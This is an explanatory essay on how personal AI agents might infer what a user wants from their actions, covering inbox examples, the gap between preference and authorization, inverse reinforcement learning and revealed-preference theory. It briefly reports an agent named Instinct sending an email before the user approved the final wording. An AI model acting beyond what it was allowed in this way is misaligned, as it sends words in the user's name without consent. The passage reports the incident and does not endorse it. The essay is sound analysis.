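# Inferring What a User Wants from Their Actions Rather Than Their Instructions

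## What does it mean to learn what a user wants from what they do?

People's actions are evidence of what they want. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases, and video services choose what to show next partly based on what a viewer finished or skipped. A *personal agent* is an AI system with lasting access to one person's accounts that can act in them, for example by sending mail or changing a calendar. It can see which messages its user answers or deletes and how they rewrite drafts before sending them, and it could use this to infer what they want without any instruction. Whether it should depends on how good the behavior is as evidence and, separately, on whether behavior can ever give an agent permission to do something.

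### One inbox

Suppose a user connected an agent to their mail and calendar some months ago. The user deletes a weekly newsletter unread nine times in ten. The agent ends its draft replies with "Yours sincerely", and the user changes this to "Thanks" or just a first name before sending. The user always accepts one colleague's meeting invitations. A few weeks ago, the agent offered to decline sales pitches on the user's behalf, and the user never answered.

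The user deletes most issues of the newsletter unopened but reads about five a year, and may keep the subscription for those. Perhaps a glance at the subject line is enough to tell which issues matter, in which case the newsletter is useful even in the weeks when the user deletes it. An agent might conclude from the deletions that the user doesn't want the newsletter, and then archive each issue on arrival or unsubscribe. The user could still find the five good issues in the archive, but would lose them if the agent unsubscribed, and might never notice.

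The agent might conclude from the rewritten sign-offs that the user likes informal endings, and start writing them. That is probably right for the people who received those letters. But if they were all coworkers, the agent can learn little from the edits about how the user would close a letter to a landlord or a court.

The accepted invitations suggest that the user wants to attend this colleague's meetings, and the agent might begin accepting them itself. But the user may have accepted because the colleague is their boss, or because the colleague always checks for a free slot before sending an invitation.

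An agent that gets no answer to its offer to decline pitches might take the silence as a yes and start declining them, or as a no and drop the subject. But the user may not have seen the message.

### The terms

An agent's *principal* is the person it acts for, here the user. *Outbound behavior* is what the principal does in their own accounts, such as replying, deleting, editing, archiving or buying. *Inbound content* is what others send the principal, and anyone can write it. When the user deletes a newsletter, the newsletter is inbound content and the deletion is outbound behavior. An accepted invitation mixes the two, since a colleague chose the title and time and the user only clicked to accept. The difference matters because an agent that treats inbound content as evidence about its principal can mistake a salesperson's wishes for the user's, for example when a sales email says "as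 we agreed, please confirm Tuesday".

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. An *implicit signal* is an action that someone takes for its own purpose and that an observer reads as evidence of what they want. The user deletes the newsletter to get it off the screen, not to teach anybody anything. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, calls a preference explicit when the user specifies it directly and implicit when the system has to infer it from behavior or context. It counts corrections as explicit signals and response timing as an implicit one. The rewritten sign-offs are hard to classify this way, because the user is correcting a draft but hasn't told the agent to stop writing "Yours sincerely". Under the definition above, the edit is an implicit signal,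 since the user made it to get a decent letter out.

*Authorization* is permission from the principal that makes an agent's action legitimate, even if the principal dislikes the action. A traveler can authorize an agent to book the cheapest flight and then hate the flight. *Scope* is the range of situations to which a permission or preference applies. "Accept this colleague's meetings" might cover only half-hour calls in office hours, or it might also cover a two-day trip.

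### What they want now, what they want in general, what they have allowed

Suppose the colleague sends an invitation for Thursday at four. The agent can try to infer that the user wants to attend this meeting, that the user wants to attend whatever this colleague proposes, or that the user has allowed the agent to accept such invitations for them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The user may generally be glad to meet this colleague but not want to meet on Thursday, because of a school play that isn't in the calendar. They may want Thursday's meeting but prefer to accept the invitation themselves, since the colleague will take a reply as a sign that they have read the agenda. Or they may have told the agent to accept every invitation from this colleague and regret it this week, in which case the agent was authorized to accept but was wrong about what the user wanted.

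The evidence needed also differs. For Thursday's meeting, the agent needs facts about Thursday. To infer a general preference, it needs past cases varied enough to show where the preference stops applying. Twenty accepted half-hour calls don't show what the user prefers for trips. The record of acceptances also doesn't show what the user has allowed the agent to do, because it contains only things the user did personally, and liking a result is different from allowing someone else to bring it about.

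An observer can easily mistake a limit on what an agent may do for a judgment of its work. The technology writer M.G. Siegler has had several agents managing email for months and, in *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), reports always turning down the replies they draft. An agent with only that record would reasonably conclude that the drafts were poor and try to write better ones, but Siegler would turn those down too. Siegler says the drafts aren't bad. The refusals are mostly a limit on what the agents may do, because Siegler isn't ready to let AI write anything, partly out of a wish to know what it is telling people in Siegler's name.

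The mathematics of personalization makes the same gap visible. Xu and colleagues describe a personalized agent as a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$$

At each moment $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ given the state of the outside world $s_t$, its own internal state $h_t$ (memories, partial plans) and the preferences $p_u$ of user $u$. Since it never has $p_u$ itself, it uses an estimate, $\hat{p}_u = p(\mathcal{D}_u)$, computed from the data $\mathcal{D}_u$ it has collected about that user. It aims to choose actions that give the user the highest expected satisfaction under that estimate. What happens next becomes new data, which the agent uses to update the estimate.

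This scheme represents what the user wants in general with $\hat{p}_u$, and accounts for what they want on Thursday by including the particulars of that day in $s_t$. It doesn't represent what the user has allowed, so nothing in the formula marks an action as off limits when the user would like its result. A designer could write permissions into $s_t$ or restrict the list of available actions, but someone would have to supply those permissions, because estimating preferences more accurately won't produce them.

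Another problem with the loop is that if the agent starts archiving the newsletter, the user loses the chance to open the tenth issue. The data then no longer includes the openings that would have counted against the agent's conclusion.

Xu and colleagues also sort preferences by subject. Preferences about how a person communicates, such as tone, are often stable from task to task, while preferences about topics vary more with context. So the sign-offs may well generalize better than the deletions on average, though tone also depends heavily on who is reading.

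### Why instructions are not enough

Guesswork is necessary because users write down only a little of what they want. Xu and colleagues note that explicit signals are often highly informative but typically sparse, and the inbox example suggests why.

One reason users don't write such instructions is the time it takes. Deleting the newsletter takes perhaps two seconds each time, or about a minute and a half a year. An accurate instruction ("drop it unless the issue covers pensions or our competitors") would take about as long to write and would need revising whenever the user's interests changed, so it is sensible not to write one.

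Instructions are also incomplete, and people tend to notice what is missing only after something goes wrong. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, describes working on a reply to a company's PR representative through an agent called Instinct, which sent the email before Bhatia had approved the final wording. No harm came of it, but it was only then that Bhatia told the agent to always ask for permission, even though the rule seems obvious. Even with a short rule like "decline sales pitches", it is unclear whether the rule covers a renewal offer from a current supplier or a former coworker raising money for a startup, and the user would have to add an instruction to settle each case.

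Users also have some preferences they can't put into words. A user may know that "Yours sincerely" is wrong for a given letter without being able to state the rule for choosing between "Thanks" and a bare first name. Sometimes people don't know what to ask for until they have it. Siegler's inbox overview, for example, shows which replies are still outstanding and holding up other tasks, which Siegler liked but had never explicitly asked for.

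Agent makers often compare their products to a good human assistant. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo of OpenAI made this comparison to introduce ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that draws on chats, feedback and connected apps such as Gmail and Google Calendar. Simo argued that the best assistants understand people's preferences and anticipate their needs, and that AI should do so without waiting for a prompt. That is a fair description of what people want from help, but a human assistant also gets told things, asks when unsure, and starts the job with some agreement about what it includes. Instructions also have an advantage that watching the user can't match, because the user addresses them to the agent, while an action such as a deletion isn't addressed to anyone.

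### What the agents of late 2026 can see and do

The technical obstacles to acting on a guess about what a user wants are mostly gone. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that an agent can in theory read a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply on its own. How much of this an agent does without asking varies by product.

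Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent also keeps working after the user closes the app and makes suggestions unprompted. Users choose whether it can only read their email or also send it, and it checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer let Muse search an inbox for an important missed message, draft a reply and send it after they had edited it together.

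OpenAI's Dots, which followed at the end of September, each have their own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A new dot starts with very little access, and Voorhees, in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that it asked for access to other tools as tasks required them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises help that the user didn't ask for. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

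Google renamed Gemini Spark "Tasks" in November and made it free in six countries. 商傳媒's *Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (2026) reports that it can manage a calendar, search mail for recurring charges, phone shops to compare prices, and pay with Google Pay, but needs the user's explicit authorization before a purchase or other sensitive transaction. Instinct, the agent that sent Bhatia's email early, reads Gmail, sends a digest every morning and handles replies through WhatsApp. OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own machines. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes users who connect it to mail, calendar, files and messaging apps and largely leave it to work alone. A text file, sometimes named soul.md, lists such an agent's values and what it must not do without asking.

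These products can see a good deal of outbound behavior, but their makers are vague about whether they learn from it. Meta says that Muse learns from conversations and can act on details a person mentioned only once, which is learning from what people say. One of Meta's examples does start from an action, in which Muse turns a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and "learns how you like to work". The Japanese edition of the launch post, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that dots learn continually from feedback and pick up the user's preferences, way of thinking and expected standard of work over time. "Feedback" could mean a typed complaint or a sign-off the user rewrote without comment. The help page also mentions carrying a user's edits across a set of drafts,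 but applying edits within one project does not require drawing a lasting conclusion about the person. None of these statements establishes that Muse or a dot infers anything from the newsletters its user deletes.

An agent can perform well without having learned from what its user does. Siegler finds the agents very good at spotting which emails matter, but a capable language model could do much of that by reading the messages, since a tax bill looks more urgent than an advertisement no matter who receives it. Xu and colleagues take personalization to mean that the same task can turn out differently for different users. A fair test would therefore give one agent two copies of the same inbox, with the same stated preferences, and have one owner delete a weekly newsletter while the other reads it to the end. If the agent then treats the newsletter the same way for both owners, it has learned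 nothing from what either of them did.

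## How can an action be turned into evidence about a preference?

An agent that watches its user delete newsletters needs a rule for inferring what the user wants from those deletions. Most research starts by treating an action as a choice among options and assuming that people usually, but not always, pick the option they value most. This rule lets an agent calculate how far an action should shift its beliefs. The size of the shift also depends on what the agent assumes about the user, so the same ten actions can justify near-certainty or almost no conclusion.

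### The noisy-choice model

The *choice set* $C$ contains the options that the user had, and knew they had, when they acted. Each option $a$ has a utility $u(a)$, a number for how much the user values it. The probability that the user picks $a$ is

$$P(a \mid u, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u(a))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, u(c))}$$

The numerator grows with the value of $a$. The denominator adds up the same expression for every option, so the probabilities sum to one. Better options are more likely to be chosen, but even a bad one has some chance of being chosen, which allows for mistakes.

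$\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks what they value. Suppose the only options are the sign-offs "Thanks" and "Yours sincerely", and the user values "Thanks" one unit more. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. At $\beta = 1$ they choose "Thanks" 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 3$ about 95% of the time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula by modelling a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average. $\beta$ is lower when that person's standards are lower.

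Since $\beta$ and $u$ appear only multiplied together, doubling one and halving the other leaves the predicted actions unchanged. An observer therefore can't tell a careful user with mild preferences from a careless user with strong ones.

To learn from an action, the agent runs the formula backward using Bayes' rule:

$$P(u \mid a, C) \propto P(a \mid u, C)\, P(u)$$

Here $P(u)$ is the *prior*, or how plausible the agent found each set of preferences $u$ before it saw the action. The agent multiplies the prior by the probability of the action under those preferences, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two sets of preferences make an action equally likely, seeing the action doesn't help the agent decide between them.

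### Nine deletions and one opening

Suppose the user deletes nine issues of the newsletter unread and opens one. If they don't want the newsletter, they might delete any given issue with probability 0.95. If they want it but usually find the preview enough, they might delete an issue with probability 0.8. A cruder agent might instead assume that anyone who wants a newsletter rarely deletes it, say with probability 0.2. These figures are made up, but an agent has to use some like them.

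| Explanation | Chance of deleting an issue | Chance of nine deletions and one opening, in a given order |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.95 | 0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0315 |
| Wanted, but the preview is enough | 0.8 | 0.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.0268 |
| Wanted, so rarely deleted | 0.2 | 0.2⁹ × 0.8 ≈ 0.0000004 |

An agent that considers only the first two explanations, with even priors, gives "unwanted" a probability of

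$$\frac{0.0315}{0.0315 + 0.0268} \approx 0.54$$

which is hardly better than a coin toss. If it compares "unwanted" with "wanted, so rarely deleted", the probability exceeds 0.9999. The user did exactly the same things in both cases. The second agent is nearly certain only because nobody told it that people can get what they need from a preview.

Considering too many explanations does much less damage. If the agent gives all three equal priors, "unwanted" still has a posterior probability of 0.54, because the crude alternative explains the deletions so badly that its probability becomes negligible.

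More data doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the pattern continues for a hundred issues, with ninety deletions and ten openings. The probability of "unwanted" rises from 0.54 to 0.83 if the agent assumes that people who rely on the preview delete 80% of issues. If they actually delete 90%, the probability should be 0.11. A long record mostly amplifies the effect of the agent's assumption. A change in circumstances would be more useful. If the publisher replaced its informative subject lines with "Issue 212", someone who relied on them would start opening more issues, while someone who didn't want the newsletter would keep deleting them.

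What an action reveals also depends on the choice set, the options the user had. So far, the user has only chosen between deleting and opening an issue, but the agent wants to know whether they want to keep the subscription. Suppose each issue has an unsubscribe link that the user knows about. Someone who doesn't want the newsletter would click it one time in twenty, and someone who wants it never would. Ten issues without a click are then evidence that the user wants the newsletter, and the probability of "unwanted" falls from 0.54 to 0.41. If the user has never noticed the link, the lack of clicks isn't evidence either way.

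### Which actions count as choices

AI researchers call this kind of calculation *reward inference*, or inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and looks for the behavior that earns the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem, finding a reward function that explains someone's optimal behavior. A key difficulty was that too many reward functions fit the same behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme case of a reward function that scores every action the same, which makes all behavior optimal and so fits whatever the person did.

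*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Ng and Russell's original way of choosing among the candidates, which required the observed behavior to beat every alternative by a margin. This suits an expert who performs a task nearly perfectly better than it suits a person clearing their inbox. Later methods adopted the noisy-choice model, under which a poor choice is unlikely but possible.

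This early work learned mainly from demonstrations, in which a person shows a robot how to do something. Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula covers many other kinds of behavior, provided a designer specifies which options the person was choosing among and what the robot would have done under each one. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. Doing nothing is likewise a choice to let the robot continue. A personal agent can interpret inaction this way only if the user knew what was about to happen. If the user never saw the offer to decline sales pitches, their silence doesn't show that they accepted it.

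A command can also be treated as a choice, where the options are the other commands the person could have given. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still forever, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still. The robot should therefore interpret the command in light of what the person could have said instead.

To learn from a correction, the designer has to decide how many alternatives to include in the user's choice set. When someone pushes a robot's arm, the set might contain every push they could have given, or just the robot's original movement and the corrected one. The same decision affects what an agent learns when a user changes a sign-off from "Yours sincerely" to "Thanks". If the user was choosing among all possible endings, the edit suggests that "Thanks" is the best of them. If they were only fixing something that sounded wrong, it suggests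 only that "Thanks" is better than "Yours sincerely". Jeon and colleagues warn that because nobody observes an implicit choice set, the designer can get it wrong and infer worse rewards. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) and found that they are sometimes catastrophic.

An agent can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each kind so that it can trust a careful edit more than a swipe on a phone. Multiplying assumes that, given the user's preferences, one action doesn't make another more likely. This assumption often fails in an inbox. If the user selects nine old issues and deletes them together, they have made one decision, and an agent that counts nine decisions will be far too confident.

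Some evidence of a user's preferences is available before the agent has seen the user do anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that enters a room with a fragile vase in the middle, still intact although a person called Alice has been walking around the room for some time. Relatively few ways of moving around would have spared the vase, so Alice probably cares about vases. Their algorithm gives more weight to reward functions under which a past leading to the present state was likely.

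The vase is informative because Alice could easily have broken it. On its first day, a personal agent could reason in the same way about a calendar with no meetings before ten, but the user may simply not have been asked to an early meeting. Similarly, much of an inbox consists of what other people chose to send. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), which extends the method to more complex simulated environments, acknowledges that the state of the environment can't completely replace other information about rewards.

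### Goals and habits that fit equally well

All these methods assume something about how people's preferences lead to their actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone isn't enough to infer both this relationship and the person's goals, though learning the relationship would be safer than assuming it.

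Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and $p$, the *planner*, is the procedure that turns the reward function into behavior, biases included. A pair fits if $p(R)$ equals the observed behavior $\pi$. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner gives a pair that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output $\pi$.

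Suppose the user always deletes dull issues of the newsletter. They open good issues on quiet days but delete them on busy mornings. Each of the following accounts fits all of this behavior.

| What the user wants | How the user decides | What a helpful agent would do with a good issue deleted on a busy morning |
|---|---|---|
| To read good issues and skip dull ones | Picks the better option, except that they delete everything in haste on busy mornings | Save it for later |
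| Exactly what they do, including losing good issues on busy mornings | Always picks the better option | Leave it deleted |
| Nothing in particular | Acts by reflex, whatever the goal | It makes no difference |
| To skip good issues and read dull ones | Picks the worse option, except that they delete everything in haste on busy mornings | Leave it deleted, and hide the good ones on quiet days as well |

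Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Which account is right doesn't matter for predicting the next deletion, but it does once the agent does something for the user that the user hasn't done themselves, such as retrieving an issue from the trash.

Preferring the simplest account doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the behavior in one short step. Another short step turns that behavior into an account of a person who wants exactly what they do, by giving each action they take a reward of 1 and every other action 0. An account of a person who wants nothing and acts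 by reflex is just as easy to build. Neither account can therefore be much longer than the shortest account of all. The reversed account, in which the user hates good issues and keeps choosing badly, is only a couple of minus signs longer than the sensible one.

The sensible account has to describe the haste. A realistic account of a person would have to describe many biases and their strengths, so it would probably be longer than the silly accounts, and an agent that favored simplicity would reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the silly accounts are close to the shortest possible in a programming language where the steps above are short. They argue that the sensible account is longer, but leave this as a conjecture.

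Even so, people infer preferences all day and often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational, and that an AI system needs some too. They call these *normative assumptions*. The assumption that people rarely aim for the opposite of what they want would be enough to rule out the reversed account. A language model trained on human writing probably starts out with many such assumptions. The first two accounts in the table are harder to tell apart because both are reasonable beliefs about a person. The second amounts to taking revealed preference literally, which philosophers have criticized on other grounds.

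### Adding biases, beliefs and more situations

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to build specific human failings into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It simulates a person looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. The person multiplies the value of a meal $d$ steps away by $1/(1 + kd)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Discounting this way makes people inconsistent. They might take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Similarly, someone can set out for the vegetarian café, pass a donut shop on the way and eat there instead.

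In one test, a person ate donuts on two of three trips and on the other took a longer route to the café that avoided the donut shop. When the model allowed for temptation, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. When it didn't, it inferred that they preferred donuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The model roughly matched human judgment, but the humans were almost evenly split, and there was no real person whose preferences could be checked. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

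The learner also needs to model the right bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that always used the noisy-choice model. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a shortsighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they can't see the larger one farther away. The noisy-choice learner concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

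A user's false beliefs can mislead an observer just as badly. A user might delete the newsletter because they wrongly think a copy goes to a folder. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated two people who wanted the same thing but chose differently because they had different beliefs about their surroundings, and its method recovered the same reward function from both. The method assumes that people judge an incomplete course of action partly by how well they expect things to go afterward, which lets it model their beliefs separately from their goals.

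Another approach is to gather more varied evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that different sources of data can complement each other and reduce ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that observing someone in sufficiently different environments can yield a reward function that carries over to new ones, even if it isn't fully determined. This supports observing how the user treats newsletters on holiday as well as at work. But Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because a person's unknown biases can be present in every environment.

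People also change how they act as they learn, but most methods in this line of research treat a person's way of acting as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead infers rewards from someone who is still learning to act well. This approach seems a better fit for a user's first weeks with a new mail program, when they may delete messages only because they haven't found the snooze button.

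### How much does a wrong model of the user matter?

No model of a user will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred preferences. The results on this look contradictory at first.

Getting $\beta$ wrong is fairly harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent with the wrong $\beta$ will still correctly rank possible ways of behaving if the rest of its model is right. This is because the error only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains. But the agent could still misjudge how strongly the user feels, and so whether a preference is worth an interruption.

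Skalse and Abate show that the noisy-choice model tolerates much more error if the agent only needs to know what is best, not how everything else ranks. The model then works for any user who, in every situation, takes the best action most often and has some chance of taking each of the others. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. The user who deletes good issues on busy mornings doesn't meet even the noisy-choice model's looser condition, because the action they usually take in that situation isn't the best one for them.

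Other mistakes are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how differently the true and inferred reward functions would rank possible behavior, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that if the agent is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what actions lead to, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is very large.

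A small error about how much the user values the future can badly distort the inferred reward function. Suppose the agent thinks that the user values tomorrow at 0.9 times today. Its inferred reward function could then wrongly include a gain of 100 points today followed by a loss of 111.1 tomorrow. Because 111.1 × 0.9 ≈ 100, the two cancel, and no behavior could reveal the mistake. But if the user values tomorrow at 0.91 times today, the pair adds up to about −1.1. If both amounts were 100 times larger, the total would be about −111, which could outweigh everything the agent inferred correctly.

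Skalse and Abate also show that nearly identical behavior can come from very different reward functions. A user who opens 51% of issues and one who opens 49% look almost the same, but one prefers opening and the other prefers deleting. The agent can't tell whether they are both close to indifferent, in which case a mistake matters little to them, or have strong preferences but act carelessly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove a negative result of their own: in tasks with continuous actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead it to a badly wrong reward. But they had to construct that person artificially, by altering their behavior at exactly the actions that the learner observed. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the error has a limit:

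$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's real behavior $\pi^*$ in the situations the person encounters, and $c$ is a constant from the condition. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit. Roughly, the condition rules out people who would switch from chocolate to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

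Hong and colleagues then tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to crash early because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, and gave the learner models of the player that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to how people really played, the better the learner inferred their goals. Results were similar for simulated players who were shortsighted, overconfident or still learning.

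In the lander experiments, though, the learner only had to find one number, the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward function, and they note that restricting the possibilities might avoid some of their negative results. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. An agent that asks one narrow question, such as whether the user wants this newsletter, and has considered the main alternative explanations is closer to the lander experiments. An agent that tries to learn everything its user cares about from their mailbox is much closer to Skalse and Abate's worst case.

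Recent methods still need a good model of the person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a simpler way to compute the reward, but points out that if people don't decide in the way the method assumes, the answer is still well defined but may not be their actual reward. An agent can therefore get a precise but wrong result with no sign of the error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers people who consistently pursue a slightly mistaken version of their own goal. With enough data, an agent that learns from them does about as well in new environments as they would, so it also inherits their mistake. The method doesn't cover people who never vary their choices, because it uses that variation to infer how much more they value one option than another.

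An agent may not need to settle on one explanation before it acts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about predicting AI systems rather than people, examines which actions remain possible when a system's behavior only partly reveals its picture of the world. A personal agent could similarly keep every explanation that still fits the user's behavior and check what the user would lose from each step if that explanation were true. Keeping an unwanted newsletter takes two seconds of the user's time a week, while unsubscribing from a wanted one loses them the previews and about five good issues a year. At a probability of 0.54, unsubscribing is therefore a poor choice.

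## Do people's choices reveal what they prefer?

The methods above treat a preference as something behind an action that an observer has to infer. Some economists instead define a preference as a pattern in what a person chooses. By this definition, a user who deletes nine in ten newsletters prefers deleting them, and an observer who has the pattern right has nothing further to get wrong. Most philosophers of economics reject this view. Their reasons matter for a personal agent because they show how it can record someone's actions accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about what that person wants.

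### Samuelson's program

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility, the quantity that shoppers supposedly maximize. Economists widely thought nobody could measure utility, so Samuelson wanted to start from purchases, which anyone can observe.

Samuelson's key assumption was the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2023) states it for two bundles of goods, B and C. If a consumer buys B when C is available, then B must be unavailable whenever they buy C. Suppose someone with $10 for lunch buys soup for $8 when they could have had a sandwich for $7. The next day they buy the sandwich. They have broken the axiom if the soup still costs $8, but not if it now costs $12, because then they couldn't afford it.

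The axiom also works without prices. Write $c(A)$ for what a person chooses from a set of options $A$. For two different options $a$ and $b$,

$$c(A) = a,\quad b \in A,\quad a \in B \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; c(B) \neq b$$

One rule for consistent choice is that someone who once picks $a$ over $b$ never picks $b$ when $a$ is available. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) explain in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that a person whose choices from every possible set obey this rule acts exactly as if they ranked the options and always took the top one. If their choices break the rule, no ranking can account for all of them.

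Real records cover only some sets of options, so a shopper could take tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea without breaking the weak axiom, if each pair came up separately. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices in situations they haven't observed. An agent does much the same when it fits a ranking to a month of mail and uses it to guess what the user would do with a new message.

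### A method, a rule about evidence and a definition

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out that people use "revealed preference" to mean different things. It can mean the research program, with its tools for deriving utility functions from choices, or the claim that economists should accept only choices as evidence and disregard what people say about themselves. It can also mean the claim that "she prefers X to Y" is just a short way of saying that she would choose X in some circumstances where Y was available. Beck calls this last claim behaviorism.

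A designer can use the method without accepting either claim. An agent could fit a ranking to the user's deletions and still revise it when the user types "I like this newsletter". If the agent ignored the message because the deletions outnumbered it, it would be following the rule about evidence. The deletions would settle what the user prefers, regardless of what the user said, only if preferences were defined by choices.

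The definition is less strange than it sounds, because its supporters apply it only within economics. In Beck's example, an economist who uses "prefer" differently at work can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean it in the ordinary sense. But a personal agent, like the waiter, has to provide what someone wants in the ordinary sense, and a definition under which people always want whatever they picked doesn't help it do that.

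### Sam and the wasabi

Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. The example comes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who defends revealed preference, and Beck uses it to present what philosophers call the argument from belief. An observer who recorded only the choice would conclude that Sam likes eating wasabi by itself, and would probably be wrong about what Sam does next time. To infer the preference, the observer also has to know what Sam thought was on the spoon, which would be unnecessary if the preference were identical to the choice.

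In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, Hausman (2011) concludes that preferences are subjective states that determine choices only in combination with beliefs. He argues that economists already use preferences this way, even those who believe they don't.

Hausman (2000) says in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that game theory, the study of situations where the outcome depends on several people's choices, is a particularly clear case. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, two players most want to coordinate on one action, would settle for coordinating on another, and like a mismatch least. Suppose a user and a colleague would both rather meet at the office than at a café, but each goes wherever they expect the other to be. If they have fallen into meeting at the café, the user's calendar shows the café every week. These choices reveal that the user wants to be where the colleague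 is, but they can't reveal that the user would like both of them to be at the office, because the user never gets to choose for both.

Beliefs also come in degrees. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, imagines someone who suspects that an apple is made of wax. Whether they take it depends on how confident they are and how much they would mind being wrong. Similarly, a user who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an invoice is a scam might delete it, even though they intend to pay their suppliers.

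### Can a choice explain itself?

People ordinarily explain choices by citing preferences. For example, a diner orders the falafel because they prefer vegetarian food. If the preference were nothing more than the choice, this explanation would mean that the diner ordered the falafel because they ordered the falafel. Some defenders of the view that preferences are just choices accept this consequence. Vredenburgh quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who holds that we say someone prefers an option because they choose it, not the other way around.

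The cause of a choice matters when circumstances change. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Francesco Guala, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a neighborhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give and is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs. They make the same choice, but if the neighbors started giving, Tony presumably would too.

A behaviorist could discover the difference by waiting for the neighbors to give. But Tony's regret is already evidence of the difference. Regret isn't a choice, and Beck argues that behaviorists have no straightforward explanation of why it should count as evidence. If a user has ignored a collection for a departing coworker, a regretful sentence in another message could give an agent better evidence of what the user wants than ten more ignored collections.

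### Duty, manners and the rest of the menu

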